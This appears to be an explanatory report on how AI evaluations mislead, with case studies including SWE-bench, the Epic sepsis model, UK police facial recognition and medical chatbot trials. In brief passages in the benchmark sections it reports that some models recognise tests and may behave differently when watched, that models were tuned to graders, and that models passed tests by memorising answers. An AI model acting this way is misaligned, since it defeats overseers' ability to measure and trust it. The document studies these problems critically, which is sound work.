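| Case | Fault in the system | Fault in the measurement | Fault in how people used the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | It gave a wrong answer about tax on a gift | One score treats incomplete and false answers alike | A press release promoted user ratings of a version that experts had found too inaccurate |
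| US tax chat | The chatbot didn't recognise common terms | "Resolved" included people whom staff had referred elsewhere | The IRS made live chat permanent without assessing it |
| Ontario scribes | Notes contained the wrong drug | Each system faced only two recordings, with no live test | Accuracy counted for 4% of the score and had no minimum |

The amount of testing didn't match the stakes. The UK team reviewed more than 1,000 answers in each of its last two pilots of a chatbot that tells people to check the source. Ontario tested each AI scribe on two recordings, although the scribes write notes that go into medical records. But more recordings wouldn't have changed many of Ontario's decisions, because a supplier could do badly on accuracy and still pass. The agency needed a minimum accuracy score for better testing to have much effect.

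The IRS, by contrast, had no scores that could have stopped it from expanding the service, and its managers hadn't followed up on the discrepancies they knew about. Adding a generative model to the chatbot might have helped it interpret "Debit Card", but the IRS still couldn't have told whether taxpayers were getting the help they needed.

Faults in the AI systems were often easier to fix than faults in how the systems were measured. The IRS could fix a broken link as soon as someone reported it, but the cause of the false chat counts was still unknown months after the agency asked its supplier to investigate. In Ontario, newer models may have removed many of the errors the evaluators found, but they would not fix the scoring, which would let a supplier with an inaccurate new model pass just as easily.

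## Does the score measure what matters?

An auditor can score a large random sample correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The usefulness of an AI system is also hard to observe, so auditors measure a proxy and assume that it correlates with usefulness.

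Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the benefits office's flagging system catches most claims that contain an error. The office's records don't say which past claims contained one, so the auditor counts a claim as faulty if the office later recovered money from the claimant. Every step from the records to the conclusion needs an assumption:

| Step | At the benefits office | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
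| Recorded data | Files on last year's claims | The files are complete |
| Label | "Faulty" means the office recovered money | Recovered money is a good sign of an error |
| Sample | 10,000 of those claims | The sample includes every important kind of claim |
| Metric | Recall | All missed errors matter equally |
| Conclusion | "The system catches most errors" | All of the above |

The label is the weak point here because it leaves out underpayments, for which the office recovers nothing. Suppose 100 of the claims contain an error, 60 of them overpayments and 40 underpayments. The office recovers money for all 60 overpayments. The system flags 57 of the overpayments and 4 of the underpayments. Recall is 95% by the auditor's label (57 out of 60) but 61% for all errors (61 out of 100). The system misses 39 errors, and in 36 of them the office owes the claimant money.

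### What do language-model benchmarks measure?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points like this in published tests of language models. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Then 29 experts examined how each paper got from the ability it claimed to measure to a task, a metric and a conclusion. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school maths word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

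| What the reviewers checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | 22% of papers gave none, and 48% of the definitions in the others were contested |
| Realism | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Choice of questions | 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get |
| Statistics | Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
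| Justification | Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, and some of these weaknesses are easy to overlook. For example, students sit the AIME maths exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on a benchmark that reuses those questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

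Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

The percentages in the table are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was only 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark, but a buyer has to work out whether the benchmark is relevant.

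A quiz on benefits law might contain no questions about appeals, even though it would look like a sensible test of the benefits office's guidance assistant. The office would still need evidence that assistants with higher quiz scores give caseworkers better answers.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A proxy label is a recorded fact that stands in for what people want to know, as recovered money did above. The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

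The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether others above the 55th percentile should join. The score was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes such as poor transport, discrimination and lower trust in the health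 system, which can all reduce the care people get.

Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have solved this. Suppose one patient has five illnesses but can't easily get to a clinic, and their care costs $4,000 a year. Another has three illnesses, and their care costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will put the healthier patient first. Removing race from the data wouldn't have helped either, because the algorithm already didn't use it.

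To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. These swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on different labels. The 3% of patients whom the cost model scored highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for a model that predicted chronic illness. A buyer who compared the two on cost prediction would have chosen the first, although only 14.1% of its top patients were Black, compared with 26.7% for the illness model. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms.

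Review by doctors made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The gap is small enough to be chance.

Cost was an understandable choice of label because the data were easy to get and the programme was partly meant to save money. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because the sickest patients may not be the ones extra care helps most. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using cost as the label than for using illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

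### How an average can hide a group

Even with the right label, an overall score can conceal who gets the errors. Suppose the guidance assistant answers 1,000 questions:

| Claimants | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Self-employed people | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

An answer about a self-employed person is 16 times as likely to be wrong as one about an employee, but the office would see only the overall score of 95%. If an update raised accuracy to 99% for employees and reduced it to 60% for self-employed people, the overall score would rise slightly, to 95.1%.

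British police forces compare photos of unknown suspects with custody photos in the Police National Database, and the software returns possible matches whose similarity score is above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 real custody photos.

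When a volunteer was in the database and the test applied no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That is 99.9%, but it reveals nothing about false matches. For those, the testers ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who weren't in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches that returned a false match was:

| Person in the photo | Searches with a false match |
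|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Even the figure for Black people is an average that hides a large difference between men and women. A false match mainly affects someone else in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the photo. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photo.

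The overall false match rate also depends on whom the testers photographed. If the searches had matched the mix of people police arrest, the average would have been only about 0.6%, judging by the rates for each group. The rate would look much better even though the software would be no fairer to Black women.

Campaigners have pointed out that false matches were 100 times as common for Asian faces as for White ones. The ratio is uncertain because the 0.04% rate for White faces probably represents a single false match, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

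Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches in the test, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people in the database, and 87% of the Black people in it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

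The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm. A minister told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the algorithm could run at settings with no statistically significant bias. In its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (March 2026), the committee asked whether forces were still using the old algorithm, whether police had to use those settings on the new one, and how many people police had arrested after a mistaken match.

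The government has stressed that officers check the software's suggestions, but evidence from November suggests that this protection is inconsistent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report on an inspection of how forces use these searches. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some did too little checking before acting on one.

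### One error count can hide the worst errors

A total can also hide which errors are serious. Suppose specialists check 200 of the guidance assistant's answers before and after an update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults, such as a missing link | 20 | 6 |
| Answers that would lead staff to refuse a valid claim | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |

Accuracy has improved, but if caseworkers ask 1,000 questions a month, about 30 of the answers would now support a wrongful refusal. GOV.UK Chat's 90% score has the same limitation, since it does not distinguish incomplete answers from false ones.

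The update would fail the separate limit suggested earlier, which allows no sampled answers that would lead staff to refuse a valid claim.

### What happens when a score becomes a target?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, even if nobody cheats. If the supplier learns that the office scores each answer on whether it includes a deadline, it might make the assistant end every answer with "Report changes within ten working days." The score would go up, but some caseworkers would see a deadline that has nothing to do with their question.

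Tuning a system to its grader can produce one that ranks well with an AI judge and badly with people. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o may have been another case of tuning to the grader. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can lose its value even if every developer acts in good faith, because developers keep the methods that raise the score, and over time those methods become specific to that benchmark.

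Coding benchmarks show how this combines with faulty tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR later used in its study of software maintainers. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what it found in 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults:

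| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the problem doesn't ask for | 35.5% | A new function must be called "get_annotation", a name that the problem never mentions |
| The tests check extra features | 18.8% | The problem describes one bug, but the tests check fixes for three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that could solve none of those from the description alone would score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

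Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one task when given only the task's ID.

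Leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that works from the description will probably fail, while one that has memorized the published fix will pass. The benchmark then rewards memorization more than programming skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in the year it audited that benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has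 withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

Some tests rejected correct code, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks by then. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but its audit also cast doubt on the models' successes and led the company to reverse its advice. The 30% figure may be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had picked out.

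Some recent models also show signs of recognising when somebody is testing them, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### When compliance data looks like an evaluation

Organisations often judge AI systems by records that they already have to keep for a regulator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this is a common mistake. Records can be accurate and useful for spotting problems, they say, without being fit for comparing systems. They list several things that can go wrong:

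- The recorded event may not represent the quality that people care about.
- One system may have had more opportunities to fail.
- The systems may work in different conditions.
- Organisations may detect and record events differently.
- The organisation with the best data may also have a stake in the result.

Their main example is self-driving cars. Companies that tested these cars in California had to report each "disengagement", meaning a time when the automated driving stopped or a safety driver took over. The state says the reports are not a comparison between companies, but ranking companies by miles per disengagement is tempting.

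The argument can be checked with invented figures for two companies that each drive a million miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet suburbs | 90 disengagements in 900,000 miles | 8 in 100,000 miles |
| City streets | 100 in 100,000 miles | 720 in 900,000 miles |
| Total | 190 in 1 million miles | 728 in 1 million miles |

Company B has nearly four times as many disengagements as Company A over the same distance, but its rate is 20% lower in both the suburbs and the city. It looks worse only because it does most of its testing where driving is harder.

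So Lin and colleagues are right that the totals can mislead, even after allowing for mileage. The table also shows a simple solution to this problem, which is to report each type of road separately. Disengagements still wouldn't be a good measure of safety, because even on the same type of road, a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more of them than one that tells its drivers to wait, and its testing may well be safer.

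Lin and colleagues consider a study of Waymo's driverless cars stronger evidence because it compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. But that distance is too short to measure the rarest outcomes. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, we would expect about 0.07 fatal crashes in 7.14 million miles. Driverless cars with no fatal crashes over that distance could be much safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

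One paper proposes that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret the data, stating what they want to claim, what counts as a failure, how many chances there were to fail and under which conditions. This is sensible, but the paper argues for such contracts without testing whether they lead to better decisions.

The benefits office could make the same mistake with appeals. If one branch has 30 successful appeals a year and another has 12, the first may have a worse assistant, or it may handle more claims or have a good advice charity nearby that helps people appeal.

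### When is an imperfect metric good enough?

A metric with known faults can still detect a regression, which is a drop in quality after a change. Suppose the office's automatic test wrongly fails one in ten of the assistant's correct answers and never passes a wrong one. If true accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after an update, the score falls from 81% to 72%. Both scores are too low, but the office can still see that accuracy has dropped. The office can also use the test to compare two suppliers, provided its error rates are the same for both.

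A large difference in scores can be meaningful even when a benchmark has serious faults. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, they could account for at most 30 points of the rise, so at least 27 points would have come from sound tasks. Leaked answers could explain some of those 27 points, although OpenAI had found fewer signs of leaks than in SWE-bench Verified. But a two-point difference between models that both score about 80% would be very weak evidence that one is better.

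Comparing different tests can also help show what a score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If three tests of benefits knowledge rank five assistants in the same order, the office can be more confident in the ranking. If a test of writing style also gives that order, all four tests may be rewarding fluent prose. These checks can't detect a fault that every test shares, such as reference answers from last year's guidance.

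This defence of imperfect metrics doesn't hold in several situations:

- One system has an advantage that the others lack, such as having seen the test questions.
- The gap between systems is small compared with the faults in the test.
- The office needs the true level, for example to apply a pass mark of 90%.
- The update changes something that the metric doesn't measure.

The last is the hardest to notice, because the score stays steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% in five successive checks while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level. Bajaj also classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that 53% had set off no warning and were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That percentage is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because it depends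 on which incidents became public and some of the categories count as silent by definition. The health-care algorithm is a clearer case, because its developer could have checked its cost predictions every month without learning that it was passing over sicker patients.

Faults are becoming easier to find. OpenAI says AI models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in a depth that used to be too expensive, though its engineers still found faults that the agents had missed. Faults can also be repaired, as the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm showed when it changed the label, but only if someone is willing to do it. British police had a setting that produced no false matches in the laboratory's test, and forces had objected to a more accurate version because it gave them fewer suspects.

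## Do good scores hold up once people use the system?

A score can measure the right quality and still poorly predict how a system will perform in use. Real cases may differ from test cases, and users may ignore the outputs, misunderstand them or trust them too much. Much of the best evidence on both problems comes from medicine, where hospitals record what happened to each patient and researchers often run randomised trials.

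### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it handles in use. It often appears when a system moves to a new site, such as the second benefits office, where most errors might involve undeclared partners instead of undeclared wages. It can also develop over time at one site. Suppose the flagging system catches 80 of every 100 faulty claims, and then the government introduces a childcare payment. By the summer, 30 of every 100 faulty claims involve childcare, and the system catches only 3 of those because its training data contained nothing like them. It still catches 56 of the other 70, but its overall recall has fallen from 80% to 59%, even though the model hasn't changed.

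Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, report how several medical models did on patients from elsewhere:

| What the model detects | AUC on the original data | AUC on other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| Liver fibrosis | 0.816 | 0.746 and 0.793 |

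For coronary artery disease, the model went from ranking 11% of pairs of sick and healthy patients in the wrong order to 17%. Some of its fall in performance for liver fibrosis may be due to differences in how the disease was defined across the groups of patients.

Many researchers never measure how much a model's scores drop outside the data used to build it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 75 studies of models for patients with sepsis. Only 27 tested the model on outside data, and only three had prospective evidence, which comes from following new patients over time.

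Changes over time get even less attention. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) note that new laboratory equipment, a different mix of patients or new habits in recording diagnoses can all make a model worse. They add that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

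In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They went back over 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what had happened to the patients. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

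| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Picking 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much. Only 12% of the alerts were right, and most of those added little. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 alerts.

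In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons why Epic's own figure was so much higher. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

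Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that doctors would find less useful. Because both the hospital and the definition changed, the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 can't be attributed to distribution shift alone, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than random, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so an individual hospital could have learned very little from that average.

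### The second version did better

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different kind of model, which each hospital system trains on its own patients using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time an outside test broadly agreed with the developer. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

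| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold needed | Patients with an alert who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one had a higher AUC at every site. The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only the time before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

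The sites still differ a lot. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were less likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The last two columns also measure the same alerts very differently. At Michigan, 13% of patients who ever crossed the threshold had sepsis, or about one in eight. But a patient who stays above the threshold for ten hours produces 40 high scores, and only about one high score in 35 came within 12 hours before sepsis began. A supplier could truthfully quote the 13% figure to a hospital, although the one-in-35 figure better reflects what its nurses will have to deal with.

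The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic says the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether the new version saves lives, and they say that question needs more research.

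### A chatbot that knew the answer and users who didn't

Unlike a risk score, which involves no conversation, a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, measured how much this matters. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

The trial had 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any other source they liked.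 The control group mostly relied on web searches and their own judgement.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

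The two rows point to different problems. The models almost always recognised the condition when they had the full scenario, so most of that 60-point gap must have come from the conversation. The models were right about what to do next only slightly more than half the time, even without a human involved, so better conversations alone could not have made that advice good.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes three ways in which the exchange broke down:

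- Users often didn't know what information the model needed.
- Small differences in how they asked a question led to very different answers.
- Replies mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell which was which.

Suppose the young man's headache came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. A doctor would ask how quickly it started, but a user who doesn't know this warning sign may type "terrible headache after drinking" and get advice about hangovers. Even if the reply also mentions a bleed, the user has to pick it out of a list that includes migraine and dehydration.

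### Why didn't simulated patients reveal this?

Developers often test medical chatbots by having another language model play the patient, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In the trial, neither these simulations nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted how badly people would do when using the chatbots.

The likely explanation is that a simulated patient handles the conversation better than a real one. It is given the whole scenario, describes the symptoms clearly, and has enough medical knowledge to recognise the best suggestion in a mixed reply. An auditor could instruct it to be vague or leave things out, but would need to study real conversations to know what people leave out. The same applies to the benefits office, where a language model playing a caseworker would probably mention that a claimant's new job is unpaid, while a new recruit might not realise that this matters.

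The trial is limited because its participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms. A person who is ill can check whether their neck is stiff, but may also be frightened or in pain. The trial also used only ten scenarios, which can't represent all the reasons people ask for medical advice.

The three models, all from 2024, were also old by the time the results appeared, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may well give more consistent answers and ask better follow-up questions, which would help with all three problems. So the exact percentages shouldn't be used to predict how people would do with a chatbot today. The recent studies of stronger models below don't settle the question, because members of the public didn't take part in the conversations.

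### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026, *Science* published a study that tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system got 83% right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. The system scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

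Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with 304 cases, describe how the test works:

1. The physician or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals only what the request would have uncovered.
3. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one that fits the case.
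4. When the physician or AI commits to a diagnosis, an AI judge compares it with the published one.

This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the AI has to decide what to ask and when to stop, and it can't rely on someone else to pick out the important facts. Nori and colleagues also checked the parts of the test that used language models. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. To guard against memorised answers, the researchers held back the 56 most recent cases, many of which the journal had published after the models' training ended.

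The result is strong evidence that AI can reason through a hard case when it can get accurate information. The comparison with doctors is less clear, because generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists, and the doctors in the study weren't specialists working together. They averaged only 20% in the earlier version, so the size of the AI's lead probably depends a good deal on how the researchers tested the doctors.

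The study is weak evidence of what would happen if the public used the system at home. The gatekeeper answers questions about symptoms in clinical language. One case begins with a man in Argentina who has fever, respiratory failure, shadows on a lung scan and a measurement of the proportion of red cells in his blood. People at home would not describe an illness to a chatbot that way. The design also removes the difficulties that Bean's participants had. The AI decides what information it needs, the gatekeeper supplies it accurately, and no layperson has to choose between the suggestions.

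Every case also has an illness to find, so the study can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm. A false alarm might lead someone with an ordinary headache to have several unnecessary scans.

In another study in *Science*, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real hospital cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from an emergency department. In one, it correctly suspected from the records that lupus was causing a patient's heart inflammation.

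| Study | Who described the case to the AI | Who gave the final answer | What it suggests about public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine* trial | Members of the public | The same people | Chatbots from 2024 didn't help people in these ten scenarios |
| Microsoft simulation | A language model with the case file | The AI | A newer system could reason well if patients gave it accurate facts |
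| Harvard and Beth Israel | Hospital staff, through their records | The AI | Very little, because staff had already examined the patients |

Researchers would need to repeat the *Nature Medicine* design with a current system to find out whether it helps the public. They would need an outcome test, which compares what happens to people with and without the system, to find out whether it makes patients healthier. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

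### How people at work change the result

Trained staff can also get less from a system than its scores suggest. One reason is alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention after too many false alarms. When there are 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case in the next 12 hours, a nurse will usually be right to assume that an alert is false. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but silencing can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

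The benefits office has the same problem, because five out of six flagged claims have nothing wrong with them. If tired caseworkers skim the reviews and approve a quarter of the 80 faulty claims that the system flags, the office will correct only 60, whatever the system's recall.

People also accept wrong advice. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists reading mammograms. The suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced. Requiring a person to check every output is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because the person sees the AI's answer before reaching their own.

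The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Abdelqader and colleagues describe, doctors who had a language model to help with diagnosis did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone beat both groups. But in another study of difficult cases, doctors who used AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, did better than those who used ordinary search tools.

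An auditor can measure both mistakes by comparing the assistant's answers with the caseworkers' final decisions. Suppose the assistant is right in 180 of 200 cases. If caseworkers wrongly overrule 30 of the right answers and accept 12 of the wrong ones, 42 decisions will be wrong, compared with 20 if they accept every answer. The caseworkers catch eight of the assistant's errors, so a report that mentioned only those would make their checks look successful.

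### Alerts can change the outcome

An alert that prevents sepsis can lower the system's score, just as a flag that prevents an overpayment can. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and the model raises alerts for 60 of them. If doctors treat those 60 early and prevent 20 cases, the records will show 80 cases of sepsis, 40 of which the model flagged. Its recall will appear to have fallen from 60% to 50% because the prevented cases aren't counted.

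Alerts can also bias a model's score upward. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and the patient would then count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live. That is reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed steady because some cases were prevented and a similar number were wrongly labelled.

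This might also have biased the comparison between the two versions. Doctors saw the new version's alerts but not the old one's, so only the new version could influence their orders during the study. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and changed nothing else about how staff responded. The effect was probably too small to explain the new version's large lead.

### Silent trials

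In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. The benefits office could have the flagging system score every new claim for two months while caseworkers carry on as before. Specialists would then review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged claims. The flags couldn't have affected the results because no caseworker had seen them.

This is a good way to catch distribution shift, since the cases come from the site where the system will work. It can also reveal practical faults that don't show up in old, cleaned-up records, such as blood counts that arrive too late for the sepsis model to use. It also lets the office count the alerts and choose a threshold before anyone has to respond to them.

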